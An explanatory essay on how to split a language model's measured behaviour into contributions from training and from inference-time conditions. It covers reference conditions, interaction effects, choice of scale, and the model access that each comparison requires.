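# Separating training-time from inference-time contributions to language model behaviour

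## What is being separated, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on training, which sets the network's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine what it computes. It also depends on the conditions at inference time, when someone runs the trained network. These include the wording of the request, the rule for choosing among likely words, and how much working the model may write out before it answers. Researchers who want to explain or change a model's behaviour often need to know how much training and inference-time conditions each contribute. They start with a behavioural measure, a number computed from the model's responses, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, its refusal rate, or the probability it gives to a particular answer. They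 then try to split that number, or a change in it, into a training-time contribution and an inference-time contribution.

### What a score of 60% can mean

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Training may never have put the other 400 answers into the weights. Or the weights may hold all 1,000 answers, but the wording of 400 questions fails to bring them out (usually called encoding without recall). The model might also be able to answer 800 questions but respond cautiously, replying "I'm not sure" to 200 of them. Or the questions may take several steps of working when the test allows only an immediate answer. Some of the 600 correct answers may also be guesses. If every question offers four options and the model picks at random whenever it has no stored answer, 467 stored answers are enough to score about 600, because about a quarter of the remaining 533 guesses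 will be correct.

These models have the same score but would respond differently to the same change. Allowing more reasoning helps the model that had no room to work through the problem, but probably does little for the one that lacks the facts. Instructing the models to always commit to an answer raises the cautious one to 80%, but gives the one that lacks the facts a few correct guesses at most. A developer who mistakes caution for missing knowledge will pay for training data that the model doesn't need.

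A single wrong answer is weaker evidence still. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons for one: an unlucky run of the generator, an ambiguous question, or a program that fails to find the answer in the model's text. It therefore assesses capabilities only over groups of similar test items. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, adds a stricter rule that a failure counts against a capacity only if every explanation that leaves the capacity intact is worse than the explanation that it is missing. The 60% model's score has at least three explanations that leave the capacity intact, so the score alone doesn't come close to meeting that rule.

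### From training to an answer

Each explanation places the fault at a different point between training and answer. A network starts with random weights. In pretraining, it predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The training signal is the surprisal of the token that comes next, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In natural logarithms, surprisal is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average surprisal. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no further training as an assistant. Developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Much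 research uses only the last checkpoint, and Trott objects that this reveals what a given set of weights does but almost nothing about how training arrived at it.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it further on example dialogues, people's preferences between responses, or rewards. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were typically trained, with supervised training on curated examples of written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A habit of caution could well come from post-training too. The weights don't change after post-training.

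When someone uses the model, it receives a prompt containing the question, perhaps some worked examples, and usually a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Many current systems also have a harness around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for the code that builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. A score for such a system measures the model and harness together, so changing the harness changes the conditions even if the weights stay the same.

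The network turns the prompt into vectors, and each layer adds its own result to a running sum. From the final vector it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours the front-runner:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two candidate tokens have logits that differ by one, sampling picks the one with the higher logit 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and almost always as T approaches zero. So the same weights and prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

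The chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again. A reasoning model uses many of these rounds to write reasoning tokens, which work through the problem before the final answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers, the standard architecture, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass through the network, and that each further token extends what they can compute. Some experimental models do the extra computation internally, without writing it out. One of them, Huginn-0125, was given a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars and needing larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few internal rounds it favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more rounds "glow sticks". Once the model has finished, a person or a program extracts the answer from the text and scores it.

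Pretraining and post-training change a model's weights, but nothing from the prompt onward does. One can therefore write any behavioural measure as a function M(w, c) of the weights w and the response conditions c, with the test questions and scoring rule fixed.

### A causal question and a modelling question

"How much of this is due to training?" can mean two things. One is a causal question about what the measure M would be under different weights or conditions. The answer is the difference between two values of M, and the direct way to get it is to change something and measure again. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It links each task to the earlier tasks it depends on, supplies the results of those earlier tasks, and defines capability as the probability of success under that intervention, P(X = 1 | do(A = a)). The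 "do" means that the experimenter sets the value of A rather than observing it in the data. The paper calls this probability natural capability when nothing is supplied and intrinsic capability when correct results are supplied. A third version supplies false results. As an invented example, suppose a model reads totals off a bar chart correctly 60% of the time, and 90% of the time when the prompt states the height of every bar. Most of its errors then come from reading the bars, since it can usually add the heights correctly when given them.

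The separation may also be a modelling question about which hidden quantities best describe the responses. For the four-option test, one might use k, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing, and g, its success rate when it guesses, so that accuracy = k + (1 − k)g. An accuracy of 0.6 fits both k = 0.467 with g = 0.25 and k = 0.6 with g = 0. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when different values would produce different observable data. Neither k nor g is identifiable from one accuracy figure, so estimating them requires more data or an assumption about guessing.

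*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a different hidden quantity for each question, the probability that the model solves it under a limited computing budget. Two thresholds then mark off the questions that the model practically never solves and those it solves reliably. This distinguishes a model that always answers the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly from one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time, although both average 60%. But the analyst chooses the threshold for "reliably", and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would reclassify every question for the second model without any change in the model itself.

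Confusing the two questions leads to two kinds of error. If doubling the reasoning allowance raises the score from 60% to 75%, the causal effect is 15 percentage points, but this doesn't show whether the model recalled more facts, carried out more steps or merely declined less often. Conversely, a description in which the model knows 80% of the answers and declines one time in four may fit the responses perfectly but still predict the effects of retraining poorly. Training the model to decline less often might also change what it knows, which only an experiment would show.

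### Why a split needs a reference condition

Weights and conditions enter M separately, but their effects on behaviour are not independent. Training stores knowledge in the weights and also determines what a prompt can do.

This is visible early in pretraining. Trott describes a 2024 article in which Tyler Chang and co-authors compared small transformers at successive checkpoints with n-gram models, which predict a word only by counting how often it has followed the preceding n − 1 words. The transformers came to resemble the one-word model first, then peaked in similarity to the two-, three-, four- and five-word models in that order, as they learned to use longer stretches of context. The ability to learn from examples in a prompt also develops during training. Van Duijn and colleagues recount the discovery of induction heads, pairs or larger groups of components that find an earlier occurrence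 of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These appear at a particular phase of training, together with a sharp rise in that ability. The same examples would therefore contribute little before that phase and a good deal after it.

Long reasoning is the most consequential case. Millière and Rathkopf stress that the same model can go from failing a task to succeeding when it is allowed to write a longer chain of reasoning. The extra length is added at inference, but developers train reasoning models specifically to benefit from it, so it is unclear whether to attribute the gain to inference or to training.

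It depends on where one starts counting. Take four invented scores:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 34% |
| Reasoning model | 42% | 60% |

Starting from the base model with short reasoning, changing the weights adds 12 points and lengthening the reasoning adds 4. That accounts for 16 of the 30 points between the extremes, and the other 14 are an interaction, an effect that neither change has by itself. Starting from the reasoning model with long reasoning, going back to the base weights removes 26 points and going back to short reasoning removes 18, which add up to more than the 30-point difference. Both calculations are correct, but they use different reference conditions, the model and response settings from which both contributions are measured. A training-time contribution is the part of a measure that changes when the weights change and the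 response conditions stay at the reference. An inference-time contribution is the part that changes when the response conditions change and the weights stay at the reference, and neither contribution is a component inside the network.

Some definitions of capability already include a reference. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance, over a stated distribution of questions and a stated distribution of prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Whether a capability counts as latent or absent therefore depends on which prompts one is willing to try. The distribution of prompts in the definition also depends on the model, so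 two checkpoints that each get their own prompts differ in both weights and conditions.

The choice of reference has affected the results of published comparisons. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at keeping subject and verb in agreement across nested clauses. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. A base model is an awkward reference for a related reason. Van Duijn and colleagues note that it may fail to answer in the required format even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. In that case, part of the apparent gain from post-training is only the ability to follow the format.

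### Competence and performance

This distinction resembles an older one in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, which also depends on other factors. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, brought the distinction to machine learning. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the verb, whereas one who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. The distinction explains why a wrong answer need not mean missing knowledge, but it does not match the one between training and inference, because training can also cause failures of performance. A cautious habit, for example, is stored in the weights but only masks what the model knows. Millière and Rathkopf describe another case in small networks trained on modular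 addition, where memorised answers continued to interfere with the results after a general method had formed.

Competence cannot be observed directly, which is a standing objection to separating it from performance. Chesi (2024), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, points out that performance is the only empirical evidence, and complains that linguists use the distinction to avoid dealing with awkward data. Chomsky himself accepted that the rules have to come from the data of performance. With language models, researchers disagree over what to measure. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that competence lies in the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences, and performance in its answers to prompts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) measures competence with probes, simple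 classifiers that read a property off the model's internal activations. It reports that training on instructions improved prompted answers but left competence, measured this way, much as it was. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, also trained a simple classifier on the activations of an older model, BERT, and got 79% accuracy, but counted that as performance. For Gawin, competence meant that word pairs with the same kind of relation lie close together in the model's internal space, which they did only after further training. The two papers disagree on whether later training changes competence at least partly because they measured different things under that name.

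## Choosing comparisons that can support a split

### One number, two unknowns

One accuracy figure could not separate stored answers from lucky guesses, and a single choice frequency has the same problem. Suppose a language model chooses repeatedly between options A and B. Training has given it a value for each option, and Δv is the value of A minus the value of B. A second parameter, β, is the consistency with which the model's choices follow those values. A standard formula gives the probability of choosing A:

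p = σ(βΔv), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. At β = 0 the model picks at random regardless of the options' values, and at a very high β it nearly always picks the better option.

If the model picks A 88% of the time, the formula fits with Δv = 1 and β = 2, a small difference in value that the model follows closely. It fits equally well with Δv = 2 and β = 1, a larger difference that the model follows loosely. In both cases βΔv = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Another ten thousand choices between A and B would give a more exact value for p but would not separate the two cases, because only the product βΔv is identifiable. It equals the log-odds of choosing A, log(p/(1 − p)).

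Treating Δv as the training-time part and β as the inference-time part would be another assumption, though a convenient one, since post-training might also make a model's choices more consistent. The choice of labels only matters once both parameters can be estimated.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't help distinguish the two cases. At temperature T, p becomes σ(βΔv/T), so going from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the share of A from 88% to 73% in both cases, because it divides both products by the same known factor. We could have predicted the 73% from the 88% without running the test.

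A pair of options with a known difference in value makes it possible to estimate β and Δv separately. Suppose C is worth exactly one unit more than D. If the model picks C 88% of the time, β is 2 and Δv for A and B is 1. If it picks C 73% of the time, β is 1 and Δv is 2. This calculation assumes that β is the same for both pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, get their known values from a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. They use a fixed learning rule to compute each machine's value from the points the player has received so far, so β measures consistency per point. Their fuller formula adds weights for the uncertainty of a machine's payout and for repeating the last choice. They show that the data identify all the weights if no predictor is an exact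 combination of the others. For example, if a machine's advantage in points were always proportional to its extra uncertainty, a preference for uncertainty could not be separated from a preference for points, however many rounds were played. The estimates still depend on the learning rule being right. A model whose internal values were twice as far apart as the rule implies would get a β twice as high. If a model almost never picks the worse machine, the estimate of β can rise to whatever limit the analyst has set.

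### Fixing the scale by convention

When no values are known, analysts usually set one parameter to a constant. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) leave out the separate consistency parameter and multiply the reward by β, which they therefore call sensitivity to reward. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits one family of models with a consistency parameter and another with a sensitivity parameter. In their simplest forms, the two families predict the same choices. So, given identical data, one analyst could report that people differ in how randomly they choose, and another that they differ in how much they care about reward.

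The convention can also change which effects an analyst finds. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) simulated 20 participants trying to detect a faint signal. The participants differed mainly in their criterion (how readily they reported a signal), which the simulation tied to an outside factor F. When the analysis fixed noise at 1, as is standard, it correctly found a strong correlation between F and the criterion. When it fixed sensitivity at 1 instead, F correlated most strongly with the noise. Every estimate is an amount per unit of the fixed parameter, and van Maanen and Miletić recommend writing out the units, as in litres per kilometre.

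They also repeat Donkin, Brown and Heathcote's warning that fixing the scale in every condition can impose too many constraints. Suppose a model picks A 73% of the time with short reasoning and 88% with long reasoning, so that the log-odds go from 1 to 2. An analyst who sets β = 1 in both conditions has to conclude that the learned values doubled, although the weights did not change. If the analyst instead sets β = 1 only for short reasoning, and holds Δv constant because the weights are the same, then β = 2 for long reasoning. The second reading is more natural, but long reasoning could also lead the model to work out different values. An analyst can test this with many pairs of options, because if only β changes, longer reasoning must multiply the log-odds of every pair by the same factor.

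Test scores have the same ambiguity. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) model the log-odds of a correct answer as aθ + b, up to a constant, where θ is the model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Doubling every θ and halving every a leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers prove that the responses identify these parameters only up to rank order. A model with a fitted ability of 2 is therefore more able than one with 1, but not meaningfully twice as able.

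### Two sets of weights, two response conditions

To split a score between training and reasoning length, the smallest adequate comparison is the two-by-two layout used earlier. These new scores are also invented:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 45% |
| Trained model | 46% | 74% |

The base model with short reasoning scores 40, and the trained model with long reasoning scores 74. Comparing only these two gives a gain of 34 points but no basis for dividing it between training and inference. Scores for the other two combinations make a split possible, but training contributes 6 points or 29 depending on which change is made first. If the weights change first, training adds 6 points (40 to 46) and longer reasoning then adds 28 (46 to 74). If the reasoning is lengthened first, it adds 5 points (40 to 45) and training then adds 29 (45 to 74).

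Subtracting the two separate effects from the gain leaves the interaction:

74 − 46 − 45 + 40 = 23 points

So the 34-point gain consists of 6 points from training alone, 5 from length alone and another 23 that appear only when the two are combined. Published splits of the gains from reasoning models have the same three parts. Leaving out one score can hide most of this split. Without the base model's score with long reasoning, the gain would look like 6 points from training and 28 from length, and a reader might expect longer reasoning to help the base model almost as much.

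All four cells need the same questions, scoring rule and answer format, or the interaction will also include the effects of any differences in these. The interaction needs more data than a simple difference does, because it combines the sampling error of four scores instead of two. If each score comes from its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points for the effect of length on the base model and about 3 for the interaction. With samples of 100, the interaction's standard error is nearly 10 points, so an estimated interaction of 23 points would be only a little more than two standard errors from zero.

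### What to do with the interaction

The simplest option is to report the interaction as a third number. A reader then knows what each change does alone from the reference condition and how much of the combined effect depends on having both changes. However, this doesn't give a single share for training, and in this example the interaction is the largest of the three numbers.

Another option is to fix the order in which training and reasoning length are counted, but that order needs a reason. If a company already has the trained model and is deciding whether to pay for longer reasoning, the relevant effect of length is 28 points. If it will use long reasoning anyway and is deciding whether the training is worth its cost, the relevant effect of training is 29 points. These add up to far more than 34 because each includes the whole interaction. Training happens before inference, but that isn't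 a good enough reason to count it first, because any test of the base model also has to use some reasoning length, which could have been the long one.

One can also average over the orders. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each factor its average contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. Here that is (6 + 29)/2 = 17.5 points for training and (28 + 5)/2 = 16.5 for length. The shares add up to 34 and don't favour either order. With two factors, this splits the interaction equally between them.

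The average divides credit among the factors but doesn't predict the effect of any action. No single change in the table moves the score by 17.5 points. The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the factors. Suppose the training had two stages, and the 23 points appear only when both stages and long reasoning are present. Counting the stages separately divides the 23 points three ways, so length's share falls from 16.5 to about 12.7 points even though no score has changed. Adding factors also increases the work quickly, since three factors with two settings each have eight cells and six orders.

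Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this average, the Shapley value, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to divide the improvement in image classifiers over time among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. They used it because their statistical model was nonlinear, so ratios of its coefficients could not give the shares. Computing power accounted for 30–55% of the improvement and algorithms for 25–70%, depending on which two classifiers they compared.

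Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, but that growth in computing power had still contributed more to performance gains than better algorithms had. Their preferred statistical model assumed that better algorithms multiply a language model's effective size and data by the same factor at every scale. Versions without that assumption predicted held-out results about as well, which suggests that these data could not show whether the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale.

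Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the interaction by experiment. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the scale of the comparison. Improvements also overlapped, since multiplying their separate effects predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another. Algorithms and computing power both belong to training, but the same arithmetic applies to weights and reasoning length.

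None of these options can settle whether the 23 points in the invented table belong to training or to length. Exact scores wouldn't help, because the points disappear when either factor is removed. The four scores also don't show which mechanism is responsible. Training may have taught the model how to use a long chain of reasoning, or it may have added knowledge that the model can apply only in several steps.

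### Percentage points or log-odds

Using the figure of 23 also assumes that percentage points are the right unit. Whether two effects add up can depend on the scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example credited to Geoffrey Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

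Accuracy has the same difficulty because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. In the next invented example, training and longer reasoning each add exactly 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer, on three tests of different difficulty:

| | Neither change | Either change alone | Both changes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 2% | 5% | 12% | +4 points |
| Medium test | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0 |
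| Easy test | 88% | 95% | 98% | −4 points |

In percentage points, the two changes seem to reinforce each other on the hard test and to duplicate each other on the easy one. In log-odds, they don't interact on any of the tests. The pattern appears in percentage points because differences are compressed near the floor of 0% and the ceiling of 100%. On a four-option test, guessing puts the floor closer to 25%, and ordinary log-odds don't correct for that.

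A change of scale can reverse an interaction. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company that offers mentoring to reduce quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is larger on site in percentage points (a fall of 13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in log-odds (a fall of 1.46 against 0.59). Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent the most resignations should use percentage points, while one that expects conditions on site to improve might care more about the underlying dissatisfaction, which their model measures in log-odds.

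Wagenmakers and colleagues stress that floors and ceilings are one case of a wider problem, which arises whenever researchers observe one quantity and draw conclusions about another that isn't proportional to it. Loftus (1978) showed this for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. He took four invented recall rates in which forgetting was faster in one condition than in the other, and related them to the quality of the stored memory by four different steadily rising curves. The difference in forgetting remained under two of the curves, disappeared under a third and reversed under the fourth. Researchers could not tell from the recall rates alone which curve was right. When Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed the field 33 years later, they found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem.

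The 23-point interaction remains when the scores are converted to log-odds. The four scores become −0.41, −0.20, −0.16 and 1.05, so training alone adds 0.25, length alone adds 0.20, and the interaction is 1.00. That is about 69% of the total gain, against 68% in percentage points. But some other scales would remove the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable for this reason. Such an analysis measures each effect as the difference between the averages of two pairs of cells, which gives 17.5 points for training, 16.5 for length and 11.5 (half of 23) for the interaction. The interaction is the smallest, so the rule applies to it. However, a scale that removed it would have to count the rise from 46% to 74% as no larger than the rise from 40% to 45%. It's hard to think of a reason to use such a scale, so the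 interaction deserves more trust than the general rule suggests.

When an effect changes direction, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove the interaction. If longer reasoning had lowered the base model's score from 40% to 36% and raised the trained model's from 46% to 74%, it would still hurt the base model and help the trained one after any such rescaling. Loftus called such interactions interpretable for this reason.

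Another difficulty with log-odds is that effects that add on individual questions may not add once accuracy is averaged over them. Suppose half the questions in a test have log-odds of −3 and the other half +3, so average accuracy is 50%. Adding 1 to every question's log-odds raises the average to 55%, and adding another 1 raises it to 63%. The log-odds of the average rise by 0.20 and then by 0.33, although the effect on each question was the same both times. An analyst who believes that effects add in log-odds should therefore fit the model to individual questions rather than to the overall score.

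Rohrer and Arslan recommend stating the scale and, where more than one is defensible, reporting the results on each. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* does this for the truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly, by comparing on several scales how the effect varies with plausibility. For a language model, percentage points suit questions about the number of correct answers, and log-odds suit tests of a model such as p = σ(βΔv).

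### Setting up a comparison

Before collecting data, an analyst can write down four things:

1. The measure and its scale. In the invented example, this is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, in percentage points, with log-odds alongside.
2. The reference condition, which here is the base model with short reasoning, together with the prompt, sampling temperature and scoring rule that all four cells share.
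3. The factor that varies for each parameter. Here these are the weights and the reasoning length, and estimating the interaction takes a cell in which both change. Separating β from Δv also takes a pair of options with a known difference in value. If no planned change affects one parameter differently from the others, the data will not identify it.
4. The result that would refute the model. If training and length simply add in percentage points, the trained model with long reasoning should score about 51%, so a score of 74% refutes that model. If longer reasoning only makes choices more consistent, it can strengthen or weaken a preference but never reverse it. A model that reliably prefers A after short reasoning and B after long reasoning would refute that account.

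## The access each measurement needs

Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet can usually complete only part of a two-by-two comparison. They can ask the same questions with short and long reasoning, but estimating a training-time contribution requires a second set of weights, which outsiders can use only if the provider makes it available.

The two sets of weights must also differ in a known way. A company's new model may differ from its predecessor in size, pretraining data, post-training and harness, and a higher score then reflects the combined effect of these changes. A base model and the assistant trained from it differ only in post-training, so the difference between their scores under the same conditions is the contribution of post-training.

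The table lists the kinds of access roughly from the most common to the rarest.

| Access | What the analyst can vary | What the analyst can record | What becomes estimable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only | The questions and their wording | Answers, and how often each comes up | The measure for the whole served system; β and Δv, if some options have known values |
| Control of system prompt, temperature and reasoning budget | Each of these settings | Answers at each setting | Inference-time contributions and their interactions, for one set of weights |
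| Token probabilities | Nothing more | The probability of each likely token | The log-odds of an answer with little or no repeated sampling |
| Visible reasoning tokens | The reasoning text, if the interface accepts edited reasoning | The length and content of the working | The effect of a particular length or step of reasoning |
| The matching base model | Weights before or after post-training | Both models' answers under the same conditions | The contribution of post-training as a whole, and its interaction with response conditions |
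| Checkpoints after each training stage | The stage at which training stops | The measure after each stage | Each stage's contribution, in the order in which the stages happened |
| Weights and activations | Activations, single components, any sampling rule | Internal activations and every logit | The contribution of a component; the gap between what a model represents and what it answers |
| Training data | The choice of test questions, by how often their answers occur in the data | Each answer's frequency in training | The association between exposure and behaviour |
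| The ability to retrain | Data, training method, random starting weights | The measure for each new model | The causal effect of one dataset or stage, and the variation between training runs |

Access to token probabilities reduces the number of runs needed for the existing comparisons, but doesn't add a new one. To measure a choice frequency near 88% with a standard error of one percentage point, an analyst needs about 1,000 runs. If the model answers immediately with a single token, one run that returns the token's probability gives the frequency without sampling error. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count this among the benefits of giving outside evaluators access to token probabilities. The reduction is smaller when the model reasons first, because the probability of the answer then depends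 on the reasoning text, and the analyst has to average over many such texts.

Checkpoints only capture training stages in the order they took place. If a developer trained a model on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, the checkpoints show what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already seen the dialogues. To find out what reinforcement learning would have added without the dialogues, someone has to run it on the checkpoint from before the dialogue training. Otherwise, any interaction between the two stages is counted as an effect of reinforcement learning.

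Researchers can use the training data to count how often a fact appeared, but common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Isolating the effect of frequency requires retraining with more or fewer copies of the fact. Retraining also shows how much two models differ by chance rather than because of a training decision. The PolyPythia models share their training data and its order but started from different random weights. Trott describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025), who compared these models' predictions throughout training. The predictions became similar early on, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, though less so in the smaller models.

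Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. This produces two sets of weights with a known difference, but comparing them shows only what the customer's examples added, not the effect of anything the provider did earlier.

### What commercial interfaces offer

The contribution of reasoning is easiest to measure if the model can also answer without reasoning. As of November 2026, several of the strongest commercial models don't allow this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 among the Amazon-hosted Claude models that cannot run with thinking disabled. Claude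 Opus 5 can run without thinking, but only at an effort level of "high" or below, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Google doesn't let users turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro, and describes the "minimal" setting on some of its other models as its nearest equivalent to a thinking budget of zero.

If a model always reasons, the reference condition has to be low effort. Comparing low with high effort measures the effect of the extra reasoning, but not the effect of the reasoning the model already does at low effort.

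Effort settings also don't fix the length of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude almost always thinks at high effort but may skip thinking on simple queries at medium effort. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Raising the effort may therefore add thousands of reasoning tokens on one question and none on another. The change in score is still a valid estimate of the setting's effect. Analysts can report the average number of reasoning tokens alongside it, because OpenAI's interface returns a count, and so does Anthropic's, according to its *Extended thinking*. Comparing long and short responses within one setting isn't a reliable way to estimate the effect of length, because models reason longer on harder questions, which could make longer reasoning appear to lower accuracy.

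The full text of the reasoning is harder to get than the count. OpenAI's interface does not return it. Anthropic introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models, and Google offers them on request (*Gemini thinking*). A summary may reveal the general approach, but an analyst can't use it to cut the reasoning off after 500 tokens or replace one step with an error. Open-weight models allow such experiments. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the unedited reasoning of the company's open-weight models.

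Fewer of the newest models return token probabilities. OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none", which implies that both still work at "none", at least on models that accept it. A user's bug report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes the older GPT-5.1 returning token probabilities at that setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that GPT-6 Astra supports neither temperature nor token probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply called this intended behaviour for all 3.X models, though the forum page doesn't show the replier's role.

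Providers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Researchers separating training-time from inference-time contributions can't vary both temperature and reasoning on OpenAI's current reasoning models. They must also estimate the log-odds of an answer after long reasoning by sampling repeatedly.

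### Open models with published checkpoints

Anyone can make training-side comparisons on models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, publishes them. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for one Ai2 model, with at least one for every 1,000 training steps. They cover an initial stage and a mid-training stage with three phases, which Ai2 calls "ingredients". Ai2 then averages the weights from these phases to make the final model, without further training. An analyst can measure the contribution of this averaging by comparing the final model with each ingredient.

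The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, have checkpoints from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. *The Ignition Index* (2026) computed an index from probes at 19 of these checkpoints, 11 of them from before step 1,000. In the model with 410 million weights, the index averaged about 40 before step 256 and 66 afterwards. Step 256 is less than 0.2% of the way through training, so checkpoints saved only at the end of each training stage would have missed the change.

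Checkpoints are even more useful when researchers can also access the weights. Trott and a colleague studied how small Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They identified attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, that linked the ambiguous word to the word that clarified its meaning. Disabling these heads at every checkpoint did no harm early in training, when the models couldn't yet distinguish the meanings, but impaired performance later. The effect was weaker in larger models because other heads did similar work.

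Ai2 and EleutherAI have also released training data, which makes their models suitable for studying exposure. But Pythia has had no post-training, so researchers can't use it to study what post-training contributes. Open weights alone aren't enough for that either, because a developer can release a finished model without its base model or earlier checkpoints. Results from small open models may not carry over to much larger commercial ones.

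### What outside evaluators receive

Companies sometimes give outside evaluators more access than customers, mainly to test for dangerous capabilities before release. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A black-box evaluator can send queries and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify what this means in practice, and they propose three levels:

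- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, such as its system prompt and the topics that its developer excluded from training.
- AL2 adds "grey-box" methods, including token probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and more information, such as the sampling settings.
- AL3 gives full access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights), along with a detailed breakdown of the training data.

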